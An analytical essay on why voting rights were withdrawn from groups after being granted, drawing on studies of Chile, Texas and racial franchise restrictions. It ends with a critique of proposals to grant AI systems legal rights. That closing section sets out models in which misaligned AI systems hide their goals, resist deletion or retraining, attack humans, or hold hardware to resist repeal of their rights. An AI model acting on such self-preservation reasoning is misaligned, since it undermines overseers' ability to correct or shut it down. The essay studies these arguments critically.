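If owning an estate brought control of its tenants' votes, buyers should have paid for that control in the price of land. Baland and Robinson (2011), in *The Political Value of Land*, tested this with 1,117 newspaper advertisements for farms from August 1956 to December 1960. After the reform, the average asking price per hectare fell by 36% after inflation, and it fell most in provinces with many tenants. They attribute a fall of about 25% to landowners' loss of control over votes. (Their estimate is in logarithms,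 and an exact conversion gives about 22%.)

As a rough check, they used the prices parties paid for votes in towns around 1915. At those prices, the tenants' votes alone would have made up 4% to 13% of the value of a large estate. The share could have been much higher if landowners also controlled the votes of tenants' wives and other workers, so 25% is possible but not confirmed.

Landowners may also have feared that a left-wing government would take their land. Salvador Allende, the Socialist and Communist candidate, lost the 1958 presidential election by only 33,416 votes. Baland and Robinson reply that land reform was not a serious threat until the later 1960s, and that share prices rose after the conservative Jorge Alessandri won. Share prices are weak evidence about farmland. A better reply is that a national land reform would have threatened large farms everywhere, whereas land prices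 fell most where there were many tenants. But the land data are asking prices from only 22 months before the voting reform and 31 months after it, so the land result is less secure than the voting result.

Chile counts against full invariance. If landowners had found an equally good substitute for watching how their tenants voted, right-wing parties would have kept those votes. The case fits the version of the model in which democracy makes the elite's spending less effective. In that version, elites also have more reason to get rid of democracy. The Chilean army did overthrow Allende in 1973, three years after he won the presidency, but the coup had many causes, so it is at most consistent with the theory.

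### Slaveholders in Southern legislatures

Elites can also keep control of a democracy by holding its offices themselves. Bellani, Hager and Maurer (2022), in *The Long Shadow of Slavery*, used the 1860 census to check whether Texas legislators who served from 1860 to 1900, or their fathers or grandfathers, had owned slaves. During the Civil War, nearly all legislators came from slaveholding families. The share fell sharply when Congress took charge of Reconstruction, though never below 30%. It then recovered and was still about half in 1900. Families that had owned more than 20 slaves held 11.5% of the seats in 1900, almost the same share as in 1861.

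These legislators were also more likely than their colleagues, even those in the same party, to oppose schooling for Black children and protection for Black voters, and to support a poll tax. They chaired committees more often too. Cotton counties tended to elect more of them, as the model would predict if planters fought hardest where cheap labour was most valuable. Counties where Black residents had made more progress during Reconstruction elected fewer.

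Other states resembled Texas in this. According to Bellani and colleagues, the economic historian Philipp Ager found that most delegates at Alabama's convention of 1875 and at Mississippi's of 1890 came from the pre-war elite.

This evidence shows that the same families stayed in power, but not how. In the model, elites survive democracy by spending more on de facto power, but nobody has measured what Texas planters spent before and after Black men gained the vote. By 1900, a slaveholding background might also mean only that someone's grandfather had held slaves. The fall and recovery of the slaveholders' share is more informative. Their share fell most while federal authorities protected voter registration, and recovered after that protection ended.

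### Constitutions written by departing rulers

An elite that expects to lose power can write the rules for its successors. Albertus and Menaldo's *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy*, a study of constitutions since 1800, describes how departing rulers can design the electoral system, appoint legislators, set the method for appointing constitutional court judges, grant themselves immunity from prosecution and require a supermajority for any change. The supermajority requirement in these constitutions protects a former elite from voters, whereas South Africa's two-thirds clause was supposed to protect voters from those in power.

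Wealthy people may even prefer such a democracy to dictatorship, because a dictator can seize their property and no institution can reliably stop him. Albertus and Menaldo (2014), in *Gaming Democracy*, argue that the rich may support democracy if they can first build in obstacles to redistribution. This reverses the 2000 model's account of who needs a commitment, since the rich now want protection that will still bind after they have given up power.

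Using data from many countries between 1972 and 2008, Albertus and Menaldo find that democracy leads to more redistribution only where elites were politically weak during the transition, for example because they faced revolutionary pressure. Redistribution is also greater where the new democracy avoids a constitution written by the old elite. The result holds for three measures of redistribution. However, weak elites seldom get to write constitutions, so it is hard to tell how much the constitution matters apart from the elites' weakness.

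The finding supports part of the original threat theory, since voters gained more where the elite had reason to be afraid. But it also means that many democracies never contained a promise to redistribute. *Democracy, Elite-bias and Redistribution in Latin America* (Menaldo 2016) makes this argument and disputes the view that democratization in the region was a credible commitment to redistribution. A vote granted under such rules can last for decades because it doesn't threaten the people who could take it away.

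### Can the theory still be wrong?

The theory now has a version for almost any outcome. The 2000 model fits if voters tax the rich and keep the vote, the 2001 model fits if soldiers abolish elections, and the account of captured democracy fits if elections continue and wages stay low. Baland and Robinson note that statistical studies have produced conflicting results on whether democracies adopt different policies from dictatorships, and some version of the theory can accommodate either finding.

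The effect of *η*, citizens' legal power, makes this problem worse. A moderate increase in *η* helps the elite, while a very large one may make democracy permanent. Nobody can measure *η* before seeing what happens, so a researcher can explain either result by choosing its value afterwards. Acemoglu and Robinson, in *The Persistence and Change of Institutions in the Americas*, accept that a theory of persistence should also help explain when institutions change. To do that, researchers have to specify the conditions for change in advance.

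Some parts of the theory can be tested, and strict invariance has already failed. Black Southerners gained schools and public money when federal power made their votes count, and Chile's right lost its tenants' votes after 1958. The theory also predicts that elites will spend more on lobbying, bribery or violence after the vote widens than before, and that a reform removing one of their tools will matter most where they relied on it most. Baland and Robinson came close to a proper test of the second prediction when they repeated their analysis with the number of tenants in 1935, more than twenty years before the secret ballot, and got similar results.

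A more serious problem is that landowners in the 2008 model all want the same thing. Each may leave the spending to the others, but none ever gains by siding with the workers. Several of the reversals described earlier ended because part of the elite sided with the disenfranchised. Louis-Napoléon restored the vote in France to use it against the Assembly, and Mahone's party repealed Virginia's poll tax because it needed Black support. No choice of *φ* or *η* gives a landowner a reason to form such an alliance, so the model leaves out one of the main ways in which people have recovered a lost vote.

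## Counting reversals: cross-national evidence since 2009

Most of the cases described so far ended in people losing the vote, because histories of disenfranchisement start from places where it happened. These histories can show how a reversal works, but not how common reversals are or whether places where the vote survived had the same conflicts. To find that out, researchers need records of voting rules in many places over long periods, including years when nothing changed. Since 2009 scholars have built several such datasets, mostly to explain why the vote spread.

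### Extensions counted, contractions set aside

Przeworski (2009), in *Conquered or Granted?*, asked whether excluded groups had forced those in power to give them the vote or had been granted it willingly. His dataset covers the whole world from the first representative institutions onward. He measured the threat of revolution with counts of demonstrations, riots and strikes, mainly from after the First World War. Governments were more likely to extend the vote to poorer classes when unrest was high. By contrast, parties supported votes for women when they expected to gain from the reform.

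Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, finds that this electoral logic applies to 44% of the countries that gave women the vote, the largest group. Women in these countries gained the vote gradually, after some men already had it, and politicians backed reform if they faced competition and thought women would support their party. In another 28%, a conqueror or colonial power imposed women's suffrage. Acemoglu and Robinson had already excluded women's suffrage from their theory, arguing that it does little to move money from rich to poor. The claim that the right to vote is a commitment made under threat therefore covers at most part of the modern electorate.

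Przeworski's study, the best-known worldwide study of the franchise, leaves out contractions "for the lack of space", so it gives no estimate of how often people lost the vote. He adds in a footnote that some contractions may have been accidental. In much of the Spanish-speaking world, the early right to vote belonged to the *vecino*, a recognised householder of a town, and local people decided who counted as one. When national laws replaced this loose standard with fixed qualifications, some men no longer qualified, though perhaps nobody had set out to exclude them.

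### Revolutions in neighbouring countries

Riots are an awkward measure of threat because debate about reform can itself cause them. Aidt and Jensen avoided this problem by looking at revolutions in other countries. They reasoned that a revolution alarms rulers and encourages opponents in neighboring countries, whatever is happening there at the time. On 18 March 1848, for example, the king of Denmark announced that he was willing to widen the franchise after watching revolution spread across central Europe.

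The later version of Aidt and Jensen's study lists 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938 and relies mainly on the 16 largest. An event qualified only if at least two armed blocs with substantial popular support controlled important parts of the state for a month or more. Coups and civil wars did not count. For each country and year, Aidt and Jensen added up the events in other countries. In one version they divided each event by the distance between the two capitals, so a revolution 500 km away counted four times as much as one 2,000 km away.

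Each additional revolutionary event raised the share of men who could vote by almost two percentage points in the average country, and raised the odds of a suffrage reform by 75%. An unmeasured influence could explain this, but it would have to matter an estimated 2.5 to 5.9 times as much as all the measured ones combined. This is good evidence that fear led elites to extend the vote.

Aidt and Jensen's estimate is weaker evidence about how long the effect lasted. They also report a long-run effect of around 30 points, but that would build up only if an extra event occurred every year. In their model, each year's franchise depends on the previous year's with a weight of about 0.94, so a single event adds about two points at first and only about one point after eleven years. This fading doesn't mean that anyone lost the vote. A country might have widened its franchise later without the scare,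 so the estimate is better read as showing that fear brought reform forward.

Aidt and Jensen's sample also omits the most severe reversals. They record contractions of the franchise in France under the Second Empire and in Italy, Austria, Germany, Spain and Portugal between the wars. But they set out to explain extensions, and they drop a country from the sample once it falls back into autocracy.

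Aidt and Jensen's method also can't settle a dispute about which kind of threat leads governments to extend the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use Bismarck's Germany to argue that constant threats lead only to payments. Przeworski calls their treatment of that case ad hoc and cites the economic historian Peter Lindert, who found that Bismarck's insurance schemes redistributed very little. Aidt and Jensen measure sudden shocks from abroad and remove each country's usual level of franchise, so the effect of a movement that was equally strong every year would not show up in their estimates.

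The difference matters for reversals because a permanently organised group should be better able to defend its vote. But neither dataset compares how long the two kinds of concession lasted.

### Racial restrictions in 131 jurisdictions

The withdrawal of voting rights is central to Dharmapala's *Racial Restrictions on Voting* (2024). The dataset covers 131 jurisdictions from 1730 to 2000, mostly English-speaking states, provinces and colonies where Europeans had settled and which made their own voting law. It has 18,330 entries, one for each year in which a jurisdiction had an elected legislature, and the law restricted voting by race in about a third of them. Przeworski found ethnic exclusions in only 364 of more than 14,600 country-years, probably in large part because he left out countries whose regions set their own voting rules, including the United States.

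Most entries follow the wording of the law, but some required judgement:

- A restriction counts even if it excluded only part of a group. New York gets a 1 from 1821 because it set a higher property requirement for Black men than for white men.
- A few laws count although they did not mention race. In the 1890s the British colony of Natal tried to disenfranchise Indians, who were about 6% of its voters. The colonial secretary, Joseph Chamberlain, rejected an openly racial bill but accepted a law of 1896 that excluded people whose countries of origin had no representative institutions.
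- The poll taxes and literacy tests of the former Confederate states count as racial restrictions for the same reason.

The share of jurisdictions with a racial restriction rose and fell several times:

| Date | Share with a racial restriction |
|---|---|
| 1730 | 58% (11 of 19) |
| 1820s | Over 70% |
| Early 1830s | Under 50% |
| 1864 | 57% |
| About 1870 | Five jurisdictions, arguably all outside the British Empire and the United States |
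| 1920s and 1930s | Nearly 50% |
| 2000 | None |

American states and territories caused the first rise, after independence. Britain's Caribbean colonies then dropped their restrictions around 1830, with strong encouragement from their governors, and the Fifteenth Amendment ended the American ones in 1870. Queensland introduced a new restriction in 1872, followed by British Columbia in 1875 and then by the American South and most of Canada.

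Of the 131 jurisdictions on Dharmapala's list, 42 moved at least once from an open franchise to a racially restricted one. Seven of these moves appear in 1924 only because Dharmapala generally counts state restrictions on Native Americans from that year, when Congress made them all citizens. Excluding these seven leaves 35 jurisdictions, two of which, North Carolina and Tennessee, made the move twice. The restrictions that followed lasted a median of 64 years, and only four lasted less than 30, so adults who lost the vote this way seldom lived to regain it.

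A notice of a revised version, *Pan-Anglophone Data on Racial Restrictions on Voting* (2026), contrasts this cycle in racial restrictions with a "continuous decline" in restrictions based on class. This overstates the contrast. Dharmapala's 2024 draft cites Przeworski's study for the one-way pattern in class restrictions, but that study had set aside contractions of the franchise. Brazil, Peru and Saxony all took votes or voting power from poorer men in the late nineteenth century, and the Southern laws that Dharmapala treats as racial also disenfranchised many poor white voters. Still, no class restrictions on record vanished and returned as quickly as the racial ones did.

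### New Jersey and Pennsylvania

An early reversal in New Jersey does not fit the story of a frightened elite. The state's 1776 constitution gave the vote to inhabitants with enough property and mentioned neither race nor sex. Some women and free Black men voted under it until 1807, when the legislature limited the vote to white men. Historians dispute whether the state had meant to include women. Przeworski thinks it did so by mistake. If he is right, the state had never made a commitment to women that the legislature could break.

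Pennsylvania had no racial restriction on voting for at least a century before its constitution of 1838 limited the vote to white men. Bateman compares the positions that convention delegates took on Black disenfranchisement and on the tax qualification for voting. He argues that the coalitions behind democratic reform often widened the vote for some people while taking it from others. The result was not always certain. In 1835, a North Carolina convention approved limiting the vote to white men by only 66 votes to 61.

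In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the new voters are a majority and can use the vote to protect themselves. Free Black men in Pennsylvania could vote, but they were a small minority and could be outvoted on every question about their rights, including at the convention that disenfranchised them. A commitment device that works for a majority may therefore do little for a minority.

Population share can't be the whole explanation, however. Dharmapala finds no consistent difference over the whole period between jurisdictions where people of European descent were a majority and those where they were a minority. Outnumbered settlers could still exclude everyone else if they controlled the law.

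### Local settlers and distant governments

Dharmapala argues that racial restrictions spread when power moved to local settlers and receded when it moved to a distant government. Officials in London depended less on settlers' support, though they were not necessarily more egalitarian. The US federal government played a similar role towards the Southern states in the 1860s and again in the 1960s.

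Some British colonies in the Americas rebelled and others stayed loyal, so comparing them provides one test of how independence affected racial restrictions on voting. Before independence, neither the northern colonies that rebelled nor the Canadian colonies had a racial restriction. By 1835, more than 60% of northern states and territories had one, while the Canadian colonies still had none. Across all the jurisdictions compared, Dharmapala estimates that independence raised the probability of a restriction by about 32 percentage points, from a starting level of 21%. The estimate is 24 points without the Caribbean colonies, where there was little room for an increase because nearly all of them began with restrictions.

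The direction of this result is convincing, but its margin of error is probably larger than reported. Dharmapala calculates that margin by region, and the comparison contains only three regions, or two without the Caribbean. Standard methods tend to understate uncertainty with so few groups.

In a second test covering more places, Dharmapala took each year in which settlers somewhere gained independence and compared those places with others where settlers never gained self-government, from ten years before the event to ten years after. By this estimate, independence raised the probability of a restriction by about 60 percentage points after ten years. But many of the newly independent places are American states with no earlier period to compare. Alabama, for example, enters the data in 1817, already independent and with a restriction already in place. A safer estimate, which uses only places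 with records from before and after independence, puts the effect at about 22 percentage points, and it is statistically clear only in the ninth and tenth years.

Some historians argue instead that property rules had already kept most Black men from voting, so when states dropped those rules they added racial ones to keep the electorate much as it was. Nova Scotia did both in 1854. But New Jersey restricted the vote by race in 1807 and Connecticut in 1818, and both kept an economic qualification until 1845. When Dharmapala allows for property rules, the estimate falls only from 60 points to 57.

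Independence and exclusion may have had a common cause, such as hardening attitudes among settlers, and this is harder to rule out. Dharmapala replies that settlers often took power by force or the threat of it, so London did not choose the outcome. This answers the suspicion that Britain had stopped caring about other voters, but the settlers' attitudes could still have been changing.

Distant governments were also unreliable protectors of voting rights. Chamberlain accepted Natal's disguised voting restriction after rejecting the open one. After winning the Boer War in 1902, Britain agreed in the peace treaty not to impose a nonracial franchise on the two defeated republics.

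These results may not apply widely outside former British settler colonies. American jurisdictions account for 55% of the entries, and *How Suffrage Politics Made, And Makes, America* argues that American struggles over the vote are highly unusual by international standards.

### Reversals that the datasets miss

Researchers who want to count reversals have to decide what a reversal is, and their rules exclude much of what happened. Przeworski (2013), in *Political Institutions and Political Events (PIPE) Data Set*, does mark contractions. He grades men's voting rights from 0, where the law provides for no elections, to 7, where nearly all men can vote. Applied to cases from earlier sections and to Chile's coup, his rules give these results:

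| Reversal | Who lost the vote | Result under the coding rules |
|---|---|---|
| France, 1850 | About 30% of voters | Leaves the top grade, which allows only residence rules of under two years |
| Peru, 1895 | About three-quarters of voters | Falls one grade, from 6 to 5 |
| Italy, 1894 | About 28% of voters | No change, because the legal qualifications stayed the same |
| Mississippi, 1890 | Over 95% of Black voters | Missing, because American states set their own rules |
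| Chile, 1973 | Everyone | Not a contraction, because elections stopped altogether |

The last row is the most serious problem for anyone asking how long a vote lasts. A count that includes a residence rule but leaves out the end of elections will make the vote look safer than it was, even if there are reasons to study coups separately. Dharmapala's data have a similar gap. Several Caribbean legislatures abolished themselves or gave way to appointed councils later in the nineteenth century, apparently to keep legislators of colour from winning a majority. Everyone there lost an elected legislature, but this appears in the data only as missing years.

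Other datasets use different rules. Our World in Data's *Universal right to vote* (2026), which covers 1789 to 2025, does not count legal restrictions based on local residence, so France's 1850 law would not change its score. A law can also look more restrictive than it is in practice. Brazil doubled its income requirement for voting in 1846, but because of inflation, almost anyone except beggars and vagabonds could soon meet it.

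None of these datasets reliably records whether people are blocked from voting in practice. Dharmapala treats Louisiana's franchise as open through 1897, although new registration laws had removed most Black voters by the end of that year. Mississippi counts as restricted from 1875, fifteen years before its new constitution. The datasets also do not distinguish captured democracies from other democracies.

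These omissions are unlikely to be random. Epperly, Witko and colleagues (2020), in *Rule By Violence, Rule by Law*, argue that violence replaces formal restrictions where these are hard to pass or enforce. If so, stronger legal protection will reduce the number of recorded reversals partly by shifting disenfranchisement from law to violence. A researcher who counted only legal changes would overestimate how well entrenchment works.

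Even a perfect record of reversals would include only votes that somebody had granted. In Aidt and Jensen's model, elites who expect democracy to be worse for them than repression use repression instead, so there is no vote to take back later. People threatening revolt may also reject an offer of the vote if they expect it to be taken back. As an invented example, suppose elites in 100 countries consider offering the vote, and the chance of reversal would be 5% in 60 countries and 50% in the other 40. If all 100 offered it, about 23 would reverse it. If only the 60 safer countries offered it, about three would, or 5%, and the vote would seem much more secure than it would have been for people in the 40 countries that never offered it.

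Selection can also work the other way, because an elite may extend the vote more readily if it believes it can later revoke it or limit its effect. Aidt and Jensen note that reforming elites often kept control of an upper chamber or retained open voting. The historical record would then include more voting rights that were easily lost. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, so the rate at which past voters lost their rights is a poor guide to the risk for a group that no elite has yet been willing to enfranchise.

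## Would a grant of rights to AI systems be believed? The debate since 2024

Under current law an AI system is property with no rights of its own, and its owner may copy, retrain or delete it. Since 2024 a few lawyers and philosophers have argued that governments should give some AI systems legal rights, mainly to keep humans safe. Like Acemoglu and Robinson's account of the franchise, their argument assumes that a powerful group can bind itself by granting a legal right. If an AI system expects humans to take the right back, the grant gives it little reason to cooperate.

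The fullest version comes from Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher. *AI Rights for Human Safety* was circulating in draft by August 2024 and appeared in the Virginia Law Review in 2026. It proposes giving AI systems the private-law rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, which corporations already have. The proposal concerns systems that are roughly as capable as people, can anticipate what others will do, and are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals humans do not want. The argument does not require these systems to be conscious, only to act in ways that serve their goals.

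Barnett (2024) similarly concludes in *Consider granting AIs freedom* that a misaligned system has good reason to hide its goals if humans can modify it or shut it down at any time. If it could pursue those goals openly and legally, Barnett argues, it would have less reason to deceive anyone.

### Why both sides would attack

Salib and Goldstein first describe what would happen if AI systems had no rights. A company would gain by replacing a system that shares 40% of its goals with one that shares 80%. The first system could not achieve its goals once deleted, so it would have reason to resist. Courts, police and perhaps soldiers would side with the company, which would give the system reason to treat humans in general as opponents. A limited attack would invite retaliation, so each side would try to disable the other permanently.

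They put invented figures on the outcomes:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of 0 if it attacks. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein accept that other models are possible, and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

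Legal penalties do not help here. A system that already expects deletion loses nothing more by breaking the law.

### A right not to be deleted

One obvious remedy is to forbid owners to delete a system or change its goals without its consent. Owners could still decide what work it did. Salib and Goldstein model this as follows:

| | Humans exploit the AI | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
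| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI obeys | AI 1,500, humans 3,500 | 3,000 each |

If humans exploit the AI, it does better by obeying, and humans prefer the 3,500 they get this way to the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. This seems to prevent the war, but small changes in the figures can undo it. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have 3,999 to share with an obedient AI. They could not give it the 1,000 it needs and still keep more than 3,000.

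The right is also hard to believe because it is a transfer. Humans give up 1,500 they could have had by attacking an AI that does not fight back, and they can recover all of it by breaking their word. A more generous right is therefore more tempting to break. Salib and Goldstein conclude that the AI would doubt the promise and attack first. They add that humans who expect AI systems to grow stronger have a reason to attack while they still can.

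Salib and Goldstein's figures allow a rough estimate of how much doubt the bargain could survive, though they do not make this calculation themselves. Let *p* be the chance that humans revoke the right, and suppose an AI that obeys and is then attacked gets 0. Obeying is worth 1,500 × (1 − *p*), while attacking at once is worth 1,000. The AI does better by obeying only if *p* is less than one in three.

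A more generous right would raise that limit, but not by much. Humans would not transfer more than 2,000, because beyond that they would do better by leaving the AI alone, and at 2,000 the limit is one in two. The chance also covers the whole relationship, so a risk of 2% a year reaches one in three in about 20 years. However, an AI that had held its rights for that long would have gained something from them, which the payoff of 0 does not include.

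This is the same commitment problem that the vote was supposed to solve. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on political rights for AI systems. They note that if voting mainly moves money between groups, giving AI systems the vote is another transfer, and a promise to do so is just as hard to believe. They look instead for a right that humans would be worse off for revoking.

### Trade as the commitment

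Salib and Goldstein propose ordinary contracts between humans and AI systems. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power that it could use as it liked. Today an AI cannot enforce such a deal, and its owner can take whatever it earns. A contract in which humans and AI systems promise not to destroy each other would be useless, because the victim of a breach would have no court left to sue in.

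In their model of a single trade, each side gets 3 if both perform. Without enforceable contracts, a party that takes the goods and refuses to pay gets 5, and the other gets 0. If courts award damages, the cheating party gets only 2, so both sides perform.

Each trade earns a side only 3, compared with 5,000 from a successful attack. But the parties can trade repeatedly, while an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001. Salib and Goldstein conclude that humans would respect the rights because trade would be worth more to them than conquest. Similarly, in Langtry's model of property rights, an elite stops seizing property once it gains more from building.

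They also cite evidence that trade discourages violence. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are about relations between people who could already own property, so they are weak evidence of whether a government would cancel the property rights of a group it had only just recognised.

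### How long trade has to last

The figure of 1,667 depends entirely on the invented payoffs. Salib and Goldstein use smaller payoffs in the article's appendix, where each round of trade is worth 4 to each side and a one-sided attack is worth 10. Three rounds are then enough, because they bring each side 12.

Both versions make the questionable assumption that an attacker ends up with only the attack payoff, whatever it has already earned. In the appendix, a side that attacks in the third round gets 10, even though it has already earned 8 from two rounds of trade. If it kept the 8, it would have 18, which is more than the 12 it would get by trading in all three rounds, so both sides would attack in the last round. Knowing this, they would attack in the second round, and by the same reasoning in the first. Letting an attacker keep its gains is more realistic, because humans who broke with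 an AI would still have the vaccine.

Cooperation can survive this correction if nobody knows which round will be the last, a condition that Salib and Goldstein mention in a footnote. At any moment, each side then compares the 5,000 it would get from attacking with the value of the trade still to come. Trade is better if the side expects, on average, at least 1,667 more rounds. Rights are therefore safe only while both sides expect at least that many future rounds, however many trades they have already made.

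Salib and Goldstein also write that discounting future gains would only mean that more rounds were needed. That is true only if the discount rate is low enough. If each round is worth 0.06% less than the one before, an endless series of 3s adds up to only 5,000, and at any higher rate the gains from trade never catch up. This may not matter much in practice. At a discount rate of 5% a year, about 83 trades a year would be enough, and Salib and Goldstein have billions of contracts in mind.

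A more serious difficulty is that the AI's estimate of how long trade will last depends on whether it expects humans to keep its rights. Trade can make belief in those rights rational but cannot create it. Salib and Goldstein accept that mutual attack remains a stable outcome even with contract rights, since each side should attack if it expects the other to. The more future trade is worth, the less confident an AI must be that humans will choose it. The AI must think this at least 50% likely if trade is worth 6,000 to each side, but only about 17% likely if it is worth 10,000.

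They suggest creating this confidence by granting rights early. Humans could force a weak AI to work for nothing, so paying it would be a costly way of showing they mean to cooperate.

Humans must also have something to sell. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour still gains by paying an accountant $300, because she can earn $500 in that time. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might hire people for work it could do better itself, since people do not need chips to live. But if it were short of energy, which people do need, it would gain more by taking theirs. Salib and Goldstein accept that private-law rights stop protecting humans once trade with humans has no value.

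### Could a legislature take the money?

In this model humans choose between trade and all-out attack. A legislature could do something milder, such as taxing the wealth of AI systems at 90%, or confiscating their savings and leaving them running. Every successful trade also makes seizing AI wealth more tempting. An AI that saved all its earnings would own about 5,000 after 1,667 rounds, so humans who attacked at that point might gain 10,000 instead of 5,000. Trade would then be the better choice only if humans expected more than 3,300 further rounds of it.

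Salib and Goldstein reply that ruinous taxes would destroy the gains that made the rights worth granting. This is a good reason for humanity as a whole to hold back, but the governments that pass laws may have different interests. One of Salib and Goldstein's own footnotes describes how the Portuguese Inquisition took the assets of merchants whom it accused of secretly practising Judaism, and used the money to find more victims. Foreign merchants grew reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones, and Portugal's trade suffered. The king and the nobility could do little to stop it. The Inquisition kept the money, while the loss of trade hurt the whole country. A party that wins an election by promising to distribute AI wealth could also benefit at the country's expense, because the lost trade might not show until the party had left office.

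Guive Assadi gives a broader reason for restraint in *The case for AI property rights*, an essay last edited in January 2026. Assadi mainly explains why AI systems that owned property would not rob humans, but the reasoning can also apply to humans who consider robbing AI systems. One example is Alaska, whose wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it and would easily win a war over it. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards and the economy would collapse. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks seized industry and crops without compensation, and within a few years Lenin had to retreat from the policy.

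Alaska is a weak parallel because Alaskans can vote and have two US senators. We can infer little from their security about how secure property is for people without political power.

Assadi's other American example is closer, and more worrying for an AI. The Cherokee had treaties with the federal government and were adopting the modern farming it encouraged. Andrew Jackson's administration took their land anyway and sent them to what is now Oklahoma. Assadi blames racism and the government's inability to keep white settlers out, and argues that the decision harmed even the United States, because other tribes found American offers harder to take seriously and the wars against them grew worse. The prospect of that harm did not stop the government from breaking its commitment to the Cherokee.

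White landowners had little reason to fear that they would be next, because the government had taken land from a group they plainly did not belong to. The boundary between humans and AI systems could be just as clear. Assadi considers the danger that AI systems might agree to respect property only among themselves, but humans could do the same. The argument is stronger if humans and AI systems own businesses together, because voters whose pensions depended on those businesses would also lose money in a confiscation.

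### Private rights without the vote

Salib and Goldstein argue that property can be safe for those who cannot vote. American courts enforce the contracts of foreign corporations and noncitizen immigrants, although neither can vote in federal elections. Few governments tax these groups so heavily that their rights become worthless, because that would end the benefits of dealing with them.

This is right about most foreigners most of the time, with important exceptions. In 1913 California barred immigrants who were ineligible for citizenship from owning farmland, and limited their leases to three years. Federal law then allowed only white people and people of African descent to naturalise, so the ban fell mainly on Japanese farmers, as its supporters intended. In 1920 California's voters approved a stricter law that ended the leases too. The US Supreme Court upheld such laws in 1923, and California's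 lasted until the state's supreme court struck it down in 1952.

Trade had not protected these farmers, even though Californians bought their crops and white landowners earned rent from them. Japanese immigrants could not vote, unlike the white farmers who competed with them.

Governments have also seized the property of foreign firms. Mexico took over foreign oil companies in 1938 and eventually paid compensation, though less than the companies had claimed. In 1971 Chile's Congress voted unanimously to nationalise the large copper mines, in which American companies held major stakes. Chile's government deducted what it called excess profits from the compensation, which left nothing for the owners of the biggest mines.

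Foreign firms have some protection that an AI system would lack, because their home governments can retaliate and other investors can decline to invest. No foreign government would automatically take an AI's side, although the AI's maker might if it shared in the profits. An AI that could move its work to a friendlier country would have some of a foreign investor's bargaining power.

Rights can also lose value without anyone cancelling them. Losing the vote, for example, left Black Southerners facing almost entirely white juries. An AI could likewise keep its right to sue but lose its cases if hostile voters chose the judges and wrote the rules of evidence.

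Foreigners' private rights seem safest where many voters benefit from them and few compete with the foreigners. Almost everyone might benefit from AI systems as a consumer, but the systems would also compete with many voters for work. In that respect they would resemble California's Japanese farmers more than a foreign company that supplies something nobody at home produces.

### Rights that humans could not withdraw

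*Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 16 November 2026) proposes stronger rights, under a "Synthetic Social Contract" between humans and AI systems. Deleting a qualifying system would be a crime. The system would own its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and the computing resources it needs to exist. Sekatskaya wants this property to be as inalienable as a person's right to bodily integrity.

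The proposal combines property rights with a right not to be deleted, which Salib and Goldstein find hard to believe on its own. Sekatskaya argues that a system whose existence was secure would have little reason to risk a war. Several AI systems would also watch each other, since none would want another to dominate. All of them would depend for some time on human power grids and supply chains.

These are mainly reasons for AI systems to keep the contract. Sekatskaya says much less about why humans would, beyond the prospect of survival and prosperity. The paper describes a gradual process in which each side extends trust as the other earns it. That may help, because neither side has to risk everything at once. But a right can be taken away even if it is called inalienable, as Coloured voters in the Cape found when the government enlarged the Senate.

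Owning computing resources might protect an AI better than the legal wording. A system that controlled its own hardware would have some de facto power to resist repeal, and humans might refuse to sign for that reason.

### What happens after a disaster

Salib and Goldstein consider the opposite worry, that humans might be unable to withdraw AI rights, which is the best argument they can find against granting them early. They answer that humans would want to withdraw them only after something frightening, such as a failed attempt by AI systems to seize power. People would then unite, and "AI rights would not likely stand in the way." They add that overriding these rights would carry lower moral stakes than overriding humans' rights, because humans would have granted AI rights for the sake of safety.

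This makes the proposal safer for humans but less believable to an AI. An AI deciding whether to trust its rights would have to estimate how often humans will feel threatened and whether those fears will be justified. Salib and Goldstein expect AI rights to give way when the political mood changes enough, whereas the voters in Acemoglu and Robinson's account were supposed to gain a right that outlasted such changes.

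Part of the tension disappears if an AI loses its rights only for its own misconduct. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. An AI might have to report how it used its computing power, and the law might forbid it to buy weapons or improve its own abilities without human oversight. If an AI could keep its property by obeying these rules, the threat of losing that property would give it a reason to cooperate.

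But their disaster example starts with something that "some AIs" have done, so a system that had followed every rule could lose its rights because another system attacked. The law-abiding system's chance of abrogation would depend partly on systems it did not control, and it could not bring that chance below one in three by behaving well. The model leaves this problem out because it treats all AI systems as a single player.

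Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, suggest a less drastic emergency power. They argue that US law could allow humans to suspend a dangerous system and store its weights and current state, even if it had the fundamental rights of a natural person. Regular safety reviews would determine whether it could run again. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify than suspension.

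Suspending an AI instead of deleting it would make the original bargain easier to believe. Suppose the prospect of running again is worth 500 to a suspended AI, while deletion is worth 0. In the earlier calculation, the AI could then tolerate a one-in-two chance of abrogation instead of one in three. This holds only if the AI expects an honest review. A suspended system cannot trade, sue or protest, so it cannot enforce its right to a hearing.

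### Critics who would grant no rights

Alexander and Simon wrote partly in response to prominent figures who fear that rights would make it harder to shut AI systems down. They name the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Harari, the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman and the physicist Max Tegmark.

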